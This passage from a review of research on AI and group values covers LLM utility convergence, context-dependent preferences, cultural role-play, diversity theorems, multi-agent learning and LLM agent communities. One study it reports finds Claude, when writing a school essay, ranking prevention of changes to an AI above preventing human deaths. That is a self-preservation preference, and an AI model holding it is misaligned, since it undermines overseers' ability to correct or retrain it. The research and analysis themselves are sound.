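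The predictions were better for larger models. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Larger models' utilities also correlated more with one another, even when the models came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the cause is overlapping training data, although we would expect the same pattern if better reasoning led to the same values. Models that learn from much of the same text may absorb the same judgements about what is good, and larger models may absorb them more completely.

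Part of the rise could also come from larger models being more consistent. If two models' true utilities have a correlation of $r$, random error reduces the correlation that researchers observe to

$$r\sqrt{k_1k_2}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the correlations we would get between each model's results and a repeat of its own test. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 for two small models and also for two large ones. If $k$ is 0.5 for the small models and 0.95 for the large ones, the observed correlations are 0.4 and 0.76. The large models' values would seem to have converged, although only their consistency had improved.

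Even if the models' values did converge, they wouldn't necessarily be approaching the moral truth. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference that is hard to explain as moral insight.

### One model in five tasks

Comparing two models' utilities makes most sense if each model has a single set of them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do by asking five of them to make the same choices in five contexts. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script in four of the contexts, and had no task besides the question in the fifth. It chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, AI, world events and its own survival. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs ten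 times in each order and context, which gave 122,500 choices per model.

Models ranked outcomes similarly across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts. This was mainly because they preferred saving lives to receiving money, and money to debt, in every context. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts.

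The researchers also calculated exchange rates between pairs of items, such as how much money a model treats as equivalent to one life. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For money and human lives, it was 1.89 times the lowest.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Average places moved | Median exchange-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 2.7 | 1.69 |
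| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.9 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2.6 | 3.68 |

The smallest model, Llama 8B, looks the most stable in the first column, possibly because its answers were noisier, which makes real changes harder to detect. Its outcomes moved about as many places in the ranking as Claude's did, but Claude's exchange rates varied more. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

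Random error alone would make the highest of five estimates larger than the lowest, so it probably explains some of the 2.47, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. In a similar experiment on ranking countries, changing the context significantly changed Llama 70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, compared with 3 of 30 for rewording the question and 8 of 150 for changing how much randomness the model used.

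A person might also defend different choices in a school essay and a video without changing her final values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user expects. Either way, models found to be similar in one context may be less similar in another.

The country experiment also gives some support to the idea that common data makes models alike. Compared with their own averages, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher in video scripts and lower when they had no task. Good reasoning about which country has "better vibes" probably shouldn't depend on whether the answer is for a video, so the models more likely learned similar habits from similar text. Trhlik and colleagues also suspect that the effect comes from the early stage of training, when models learn from large collections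 of text.

### Models that speak for several cultures

Models also have trouble keeping values apart when users ask them to. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, used 18 models to represent 19 cultures, and asked for each culture's typical answers to 223 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured the difference between two agents' answers as

$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

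where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the agents' answers to question $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the largest possible difference between two answers. Agents who were one step apart on every four-point question would score 33. Agents who gave opposite extreme answers to a quarter of those questions and identical answers to the rest would score 50.

In the main test, one model played five agents, representing Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The most common human answers in those countries differed by 44.07 on average. The most diverse model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 36.12, and the least diverse, Qwen2.5 32B, reached 20.44. Some of the models' diversity was probably random variation. Using different models for different cultures increased diversity only a little. The most diverse of about 1.89 million possible combinations gained 1.65 points over a single model.

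Newer models were not consistently more or less diverse. The newest of the three Llama models was the least diverse, while the newest Qwen model was the most diverse in its family. So the results don't suggest that more capable models always represent cultures as more alike. The results also concern how models play assigned roles, which may differ from their preferences outside those roles.

The agents became more alike when they could see one another's answers. After one round, diversity fell by an average of 1.27 points across six models, and none of the models regained its original diversity over five rounds. The agents saw only answers, so they did not persuade one another with arguments. Their answers also moved slightly closer to those of the cultures they represented, so some of the lost diversity may have been error.

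Xu and colleagues then compared how two groups of five agents would spend a public budget, using the most and least diverse groups of cultures that Claude Opus 4.7 could represent. Each agent voted for four of 13 projects, such as health, education or security, and repeated the vote 20 times. The less diverse group concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the more diverse group supported a much wider range. The researchers call this result descriptive because the groups represented different cultures, which may simply have different priorities.

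### Separating common data from better reasoning

Similar utilities in large models trained on similar text are only weak evidence that better reasoning makes values converge, because the shared text could also explain the similarity. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that better reasoning makes values converge, and that we would be 95% sure of finding similar utilities if it does and 85% sure if it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, finding them should raise our 30% only to about 32%.

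A better test would vary data and capability separately. Researchers could prepare two collections of text that report the same facts but come from people with different values. They could train small and large models on each collection, without the later training that companies use to make models behave like similar assistants. They would then compare the models' utilities in several contexts and correct for random error. The correlations might look like this:

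| Models compared | Small models | Large models, if only data matters | Large models, if reasoning also matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same collection | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trained on different collections | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The bottom row matters most because models trained on different collections should become more similar only if something besides the shared text causes it. Large models trained on the same collection would be similar in either case.

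The questions would also have to specify what each outcome leads to. Otherwise, models with different final values might agree about money or health because both are useful for many purposes. The two collections would probably still share some values, since people wrote both. The researchers could repeat the experiment with collections that overlapped to different degrees, to see how much of the similarity disappeared as the overlap shrank.

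Researchers could also keep each model the same and give it more time to think. If models from different collections moved closer together after long reflection on the same facts, that would be fairly good evidence that reasoning reduces differences in values. If each model became more consistent but the two groups stayed just as far apart, that would support the critics who think reasoning changes values without making them match.

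## Whether groups gain from mixed values or from mixed skills

In Kitcher's model, scientists divide their work well because each wants credit for himself. But a director who wanted only a solution could have told one of them to work on the less promising method, so the model doesn't show that they needed conflicting values. The same objection applies to nearly every claimed benefit of differing values.

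### What one planner can copy

Let $\sigma$ be a complete plan, which gives every member of a group a rule for acting on what they see. Let $W(\sigma)$ be how well the plan does by a planner's single goal. If a group with mixed values settles on the plan $\sigma^*$, a planner with the same information and powers could order everyone to follow $\sigma^*$ too. Therefore

$$\max_\sigma W(\sigma) \ge W(\sigma^*)$$

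because the best of all plans can't be worse than one of them. The planner can copy any division of roles that the mixed group reaches, and can often improve on it.

Members who share a goal but have no planner may not reach the best plan. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) notes that when everyone has the same preferences, the best plan is always an equilibrium, but there can be worse equilibria too. For example, the two colleagues in Kets and Sandroni's example can get stuck with the old method although both would prefer to use the new one together. If one of them liked the new method enough to use it whatever the other did, the other would gain by joining her. Her unusual taste would help them both, but so would a manager who told everyone to switch at the same time.

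### What an order can't achieve

The planner's advantage disappears if nobody can observe some of the work. Suppose two engineers can each test a different design for a flood gate, and nobody can see how hard either one works. Each test takes 6 units of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. Each engineer values a working gate at 20 and minds only his own effort. If one tests his design, the other can raise the chance of a working gate from 40% to 64% by testing his own. That is worth $0.24 \times 20 = 4.8$ to him, less than the 6 units of effort it takes, so he leaves the work to his colleague, although his test would be worth 9.6 to the two of them together.

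Now suppose one engineer cares only about the steel design and the other only about the timber one. Each expects $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ from working, so both work without a bonus. A planner could also get both of the original engineers to work by paying each a bonus of 3 if his own design succeeds, but this would cost 2.4 in total on average.

Orders also fail when outsiders don't believe them. If the other side in a negotiation expects the planner to give in, the planner needs either a rule it can't cancel or someone who really wants something else, as the proud responder and the sales-minded quarry manager do.

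The planner's goal may also be wrong. Suppose a village has 100 days of labour, and spending $x$ days on either flood defences or the river's salmon produces a benefit of $\sqrt{x}$. A planner who thinks that only floods matter spends all 100 days on defences, for a benefit of 10. In a mixed village, the fifth of the villagers who love salmon spend their 20 days on the salmon, and the rest spend 80 days on defences. If the salmon do matter as much as the defences, the mixed village gets $\sqrt{80} + \sqrt{20} \approx 13.4$. If they don't matter, it gets $\sqrt{80} \approx 8.9$. The mixed village does better on average if there is more than about a 24% chance that the salmon matter.

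However, a planner who knew about the 50% chance would choose the same split of 80 days and 20 days. Mixed values therefore protect a group only from doubts that its planner has not considered. This could still matter, because the salmon lovers may be the only people who raise the question.

### Ten random searchers against the ten best

Many arguments for diverse groups rely on a result from economics. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between 20 of the highest scorers and 20 applicants picked at random. They gave conditions under which the random group does better.

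In their main simulation, 2,000 possible solutions lie around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher has three numbers from 1 to 12, such as 1, 4 and 11, which are how many steps ahead she can look. She checks these distances in turn, moving whenever she finds a better solution, and repeats this until none of the three leads to an improvement. The next searcher starts where she stopped. The group stops only when nobody can improve on its current solution.

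Hong and Page ranked every possible searcher by how well she did alone, and compared a group of the best with a random group. These are the average values the groups reached over 50 trials:

| Group | Best searchers | Random searchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 searchers, looking up to 12 steps ahead | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 searchers, looking up to 12 steps ahead | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 searchers, looking up to 20 steps ahead | 93.52 | 96.08 |

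The random searchers did better as a group even though they were slightly worse individually. In one typical run, they averaged 85.6 alone, compared with 87.1 for the ten best.

A smaller example shows why this can happen. Suppose there are four designs for a bridge, worth 60, 70, 80 and 100, and a search is equally likely to start from any of them. Ann can get from either of the two worst designs to the one worth 80, but she can't improve on that one. Ben can turn the 80 into the 100, but can't improve either of the two worst designs. Alone, Ann averages 85 and Ben averages 82.5. Two people who think like Ann still average 85, because neither can improve on the 80. Ann and Ben together always reach 100.

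Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. It assumes that no searcher always finds the best solution, that every other solution has at least one searcher who can improve on it, and that one type of searcher is better than all the rest. In a large enough pool of applicants, the top performers are all of that type, like a group of all Anns. A large enough random group includes someone to improve on each solution except the best, so it always reaches the best.

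### Thompson's criticism

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and presents them as a misuse of mathematics. Their theorem does fail as stated if two solutions can have the same value. One searcher might replace the first of two tied solutions with the second, and another might switch it back. One of them always has a change to make, as the theorem requires, but they go back and forth forever.

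This flaw is easy to repair by ruling out ties. It is harder to answer the complaint that the repaired theorem shows very little. The theorem compares a group with copies of one person, and assumes that the group can always make progress while the copies sometimes can't. A defender can reply that most theorems follow from their assumptions, and that people who hire by test scores do tend to overlook the possibility that the group would do better. That seems to justify treating the theorem as a warning, but not as evidence that real organisations would do better to hire at random.

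The bridge example is evidence against another complaint, that the random groups win because they are random rather than because they are diverse. Ann and Ben succeed as a pair however they were chosen, whereas a pair picked at random from equal numbers of Anns and Bens would average only about 92.

The simulation is also weak evidence about ability. The value of each solution is independent of its neighbours' values, so a searcher can't learn which solutions are promising, as an experienced engineer could. In the typical run, the best searcher scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so a group gave up little ability by including weaker searchers. The measure of diversity also counts searchers with the numbers 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although they get stuck at the same solutions. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*,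 replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

Even if Hong and Page are right, their result is about differences in method. Their searchers all agree on how good each solution is, and all want the best one. Suppose Ben keeps his method but prefers the 80-point bridge to the 100-point one, perhaps because it is prettier. He will no longer suggest the change, so he and Ann will average 85, the same as two Anns, and the gain from his different method is lost. In *Making the Difference*, Page likewise attributes the benefits of diversity to people's different "tools", which can be worth more together than separately. Hong and Page note that people's preferences may influence which tools they acquire, so hiring for differing values might bring in new methods indirectly. But they also warn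 that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust.

### When one goal rewards different behaviour

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies teams that share a goal and divide their effort among several tasks, and shows when the members should pursue that goal in different ways.

Suppose two wardens each divide their day between two dams, and the village is only as safe as its less safe dam. Whether the wardens should specialise depends on how their time combines at each dam:

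| A dam's safety equals | Both wardens split their day evenly | Each warden takes one dam |
|---|---|---|
| the larger of the two wardens' shares | 1/2 | 1 |
| the average of their shares | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the smaller of their shares | 1/2 | 0 |

Specialising doubles the village's safety in the top row, where a dam needs one attentive warden, but is disastrous in the bottom row, where both wardens have to be present.

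Amir and colleagues prove a general version of this. Write the team's reward as

$$R = U(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_M)$$

where $T_j$ is the score for task $j$, which depends on how much effort each agent puts into it, and $U$ combines the scores. If concentrating the same total effort in fewer agents always raises a task's score, and a higher score on any task always raises the team's reward, then specialising beats any plan that all the agents share. The only exception is when the best shared plan puts everyone on a single task. If concentrating effort never raises a task's score, specialising never helps.

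The researchers tested these predictions on learning agents. In a simple game with four agents and four tasks, the agents' gains from behaving differently matched the predicted values. In simulated games of navigation, tag and football, the theory also predicted which rewards would favour specialising, though the sizes of the gains changed once the agents had to move around. The researchers also had a program adjust the reward to make specialising as valuable as possible. It found the kind of reward that the theory predicts would do this, one that favours concentrated effort on each task and attention to every task.

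Every agent in a team received the same reward, so none of these gains came from differing values. When Amir and colleagues let agents with identical neural networks sense one another, the agents learned to take different roles, and giving them separate networks no longer had an advantage.

### Removal crews, Wikipedia and 615 reports

Studies of people can test values more directly. In *Why Differences Make a Difference*, Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1999) examined 92 workgroups in a household removals company. They distinguished differences in education and experience from differences in values, meaning what members thought the group's real task or mission should be. Groups with more varied knowledge performed better, partly because they argued more about the work itself. Members of groups with more varied values had more personal conflict, were less satisfied and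 committed, and more often wanted to leave. Varied values also weakened the benefit of varied knowledge. Jehn and colleagues concluded that an effective group combines diverse information with similar values.

This is close to what we would expect from the simulations, and the focal-point experiment with the Sears Tower also found that small conflicts of interest can disrupt coordination. But the removals study covers only one company, and its design can't rule out that conflict came first, since colleagues who already dislike each other may come to disagree about what the group is for.

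*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, by Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy, Eamon Duede and James Evans (2019), offers contrary evidence. They analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science, and inferred each editor's politics from how much the editor had contributed to conservative and liberal articles. A survey confirmed that these inferences matched the editors' party loyalties. Articles by a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than articles by editors who all leaned the same way. The effect was strongest for political articles but also appeared in the other two subjects. The mixed teams had longer debates that focused more on content, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies.

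Editors chose which articles to work on, so the good results could partly reflect who stayed to argue. Liberals and conservatives also differ in what they believe and read, which alone could explain why a mixed team finds more mistakes. The editors also share some goals, since Wikipedia requires articles to be neutral and to cite sources. The study still suggests that people with opposed politics can work well together under strong shared rules.

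In a 2024 meta-analysis, Lukas Wallrich and colleagues combined results from 615 reports on team diversity and performance. They looked separately at demographic diversity, job-related diversity (such as differences in training) and cognitive diversity. On average, all three correlated positively with performance, but each correlation was below 0.1. If both quantities follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.1 means that a team with above-median diversity has about a 53% chance of above-median performance. Results varied considerably between studies, so diversity may matter more in some settings than the average suggests. Cognitive diversity is also a broad category, so its average doesn't isolate the effect of differing values.

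### Hunters with tastes of their own

With artificial agents, researchers can give each member of a team whatever values they like and hold everything else constant. In an early study of this kind, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent $k$ a mixture of a team reward and a private one:

$$\alpha_k R_{\text{team}} + (1-\alpha_k) R_k$$

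An agent puts weight $\alpha_k$ on the team's result and $1-\alpha_k$ on its own taste, so an agent with $\alpha_k = 1$ cares only about the team. Suppose a violinist could play her part in a way that suits her own taste better by 2 units but reduces the audience's enjoyment by 6. She will play what the audience wants if $2(1-\alpha_k) < 6\alpha_k$, or $\alpha_k > 1/4$. A team can therefore tolerate some selfishness and still reach its best result, but this is no reason to expect selfishness to improve the result.

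Combining private rewards with a shared reward improved the group's performance in two experiments by Durugkar and colleagues. In one, four predators had to surround a single prey on a grid of 100 squares. In the best mixture they found, the weight on the shared reward, $\alpha$, was between 0.09 and 0.35 for the four predators, so most of the weight was on their private rewards. The predators caught the prey in an average of 17.68 steps, which Durugkar and colleagues describe as more than twice as good as their strongest baseline. In the other experiment, four agents had to play notes that formed a sequence of valid chords. The best mixture scored more than three times as much as purely unselfish agents did.

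The private rewards may have helped by giving the predators information about how to hunt. The team reward arrived only at the end of a hunt, as +1 for a catch or −1 for a failure, so a beginner could learn little from it about how to move. The private rewards came at every step, for imitating a particular way of hunting, and three of the four ways already worked. They therefore taught the predators skills as well as making their values differ. This can't be the whole explanation, because even when the private reward was for moving at random, some mixtures of private and team reward did better than the team reward alone, though these predators did worse overall. Durugkar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the gains.

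*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) similarly reports that populations of learning agents earned over 30% more reward when the agents partly pursued their own goals or those of a subgroup than when they all pursued the goals of the whole population.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the effect of such private goals with two self-driving cars at a crossing without traffic lights. If both want speed, they may crash, and if both want safety, they may both wait. They would do better if one cared more about speed and the other more about safety.

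They also work through a small game in which two agents choose positions $x$ and $y$. Leaving aside some random variation that affects every case equally, the team loses

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(x - y - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + y)^2$$

so the best positions are $x = 1/2$ and $y = -1/2$. Each agent wants to reduce this loss, but also has a private preference that pulls it towards +1, towards −1 or partly towards each. The losses below are the ones that remain once the agents have finished learning. The top row isn't among Wang and colleagues' comparisons, but it follows from their formula.

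| Private preferences | Team's loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Both agents pulled equally towards +1 and −1 | 0.0625 |
| $x$ pulled more towards +1, $y$ more towards −1 | 0 |
| $x$ pulled more towards −1, $y$ more towards +1 | 0.25 |

A team whose agents have different preferences does better than one whose agents all share the best single preference, but only when each agent has the right preference. If the agents swap preferences, the team is just as diverse but does worse than under any other arrangement in the table. Agents who care only about the team do as well as agents with the best private preferences.

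Learning from the team's reward alone may be too slow or noisy in practice, so Wang and colleagues add private preferences. They tested one version of their method on simulated cars at a crossing. When the method kept the preferences of two groups of cars separate, 23.3% of cars crashed, compared with 32.1% for a standard method, but only 1,192 cars an hour got through, compared with 1,674. The result is weak evidence of a benefit because there were only three training runs and crash rates varied a lot between them.

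The preferences in this method also act as a planner's instructions, because a central training process adjusts what each agent wants until the team does well. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), someone outside the team similarly fixes how it should trade off its objectives, and the agents learn individual preferences that serve that trade-off. These studies make a reasonable case that different private goals can help a team learn a good plan, but they don't show that the team needs different final values to carry it out.

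### Nine populations with mixed morals

Some populations have no designer who can match values to roles. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied populations of 16 agents that repeatedly chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma. Partners earned 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 4 and its partner earned nothing.

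Of the nine types of agent, one valued only its own earnings. Four had moral aims, which were, respectively, the pair's total earnings, equal earnings, kindness, and a norm against defecting on anyone who had cooperated in their previous game. The other four had the opposite aims, such as making the pair's total as small as possible. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type.

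By the end of training, about 70% of agents cooperated when the majority valued total earnings or kindness. Cooperation was lowest when the majority wanted to minimise total earnings. Unexpectedly, the selfish agent learned to cooperate nearly 40% of the time when the majority valued equality, although it mostly defected in other populations.

The norm-followers earned the least of any type because they chose partners who exploited them. They lost reward only if they defected against someone who had just cooperated, so their safest choice was a partner who had just defected. They therefore learned to seek out aggressive partners and cooperate with them.

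In all nine populations, two agents picked at random have different values about 77% of the time. Since the populations are equally diverse by this measure, the large differences in cooperation must come from which values are common. The experiment can't show whether mixing values helps, because it has no uniform population for comparison. Tennant and colleagues mention earlier work by Kevin McKee and colleagues that did compare uniform and mixed populations. Purely altruistic populations earned more in total than mixed ones, but their members' earnings were less equal.

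### Twenty-five agents with too little food

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of a simulated community that held a given value, from none to all. The community, called CIVA, had 25 residents, each run by the language model GPT-4o. Every day, residents could talk to one another, choose which of three factories to work in, and give away resources or attack someone to take theirs. Anyone who ran out of resources died. Written instructions made residents hold or reject one of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, tradition or power.

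The community did better as more residents valued benevolence and as more rejected tradition. Its prospects changed abruptly when about a quarter of residents rejected benevolence, or when about three quarters valued power.

If a share $\rho$ of residents holds a value and the rest don't, two residents picked at random differ in this respect with probability

$$2\rho(1-\rho)$$

Diversity is highest when half of a community's members hold a value, and it is the same at 25% as at 75%. For benevolence, the community did best when everyone held the value, whereas if diversity itself helped, we would expect communities to do best when about half their members held it. The results mainly show that some values are better for survival than others, and that a large enough minority can do serious damage.

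The effects also depend on how we measure success. Residents who valued tradition cooperated more and shared resources more equally, though their population was slightly smaller. More benevolence made the community more stable but slightly less productive.

The setting favours generosity because the community begins without enough to keep everyone alive. Its 25 residents need about one unit each a day, and the three factories, at their starting capacity, always produce less than their combined maximum of 25. Zhang and colleagues describe CIVA as a deliberate stress test and don't claim that their results apply to richer societies. They add that instructions may change a model's behaviour only temporarily, and that the exact tipping points depend on the model. They also used another language model to identify behaviour such as deception, and it may share the residents' biases.

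### Thirty agents and a constitution

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, claim more directly that mixed values help. They created communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.1 70B. To give an agent its values, they had the model write a story about facing an ethical dilemma and then describe what it had learned about itself. In some communities the agents had similar values, in others their values covered the whole range of Schwartz's values, and in a control group they were given no particular values. The agents talked freely for 25 rounds, and then each proposed two rules for a constitution.

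Huang and colleagues report that the communities with the most varied values did best, followed by those with similar values and then the control group. They also report that larger communities did better than smaller ones, and that communities of agents with two compatible values did better than those of agents with one, for example by proposing 20–30% more high-quality rules.

The paper's abstract is inconsistent with its results on what happens when values vary a great deal. According to the abstract, "extreme heterogeneity induces instability." The results section describes a steady rise in scores, with the most varied communities scoring highest. The gains do get smaller, but that isn't instability, and no result in that section shows a community doing worse because its values were too varied.

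The scores are hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues combine the depth of conversations, the quality of rules and "safety resilience" into a single score, but give no formula. They refer readers to a separate file for the figures that show the main trends. Neither of the two stages they describe exposes the agents to an attack or a crisis, so it is unclear how they measured resilience.

Some of the other measures give higher scores for variety alone. Huang and colleagues sorted the proposed rules by political philosophy. Nearly 90% of the control group's rules were in the tradition of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which they associate with consensus and cooperation. Among agents with assigned values, 80.3% were in Rousseau's tradition and 15.7% in John Locke's, which puts more emphasis on individual rights. Two rules picked at random would share a tradition about 80% of the time in the control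 group and 67% of the time in the other groups. The agents with assigned values proposed more varied rules, much as the budget votes were more varied in *Beyond Alignment*, but that doesn't make the rules better, and nobody tested whether a community that followed them would be safer or happier.

The control group is also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of diversity. Its agents lacked a detailed story about what they cared about, so their conversations may have been shallow because they had little to talk about. The communities with similar values are a fairer comparison, since their agents had stories too. But if the scoring rewards breadth and novelty, a community that talks about more topics and proposes more unusual rules will tend to score higher. To find out whether mixed values make a group more capable, researchers would need to test both kinds of community on tasks with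 known answers, or have them live under the rules they write.
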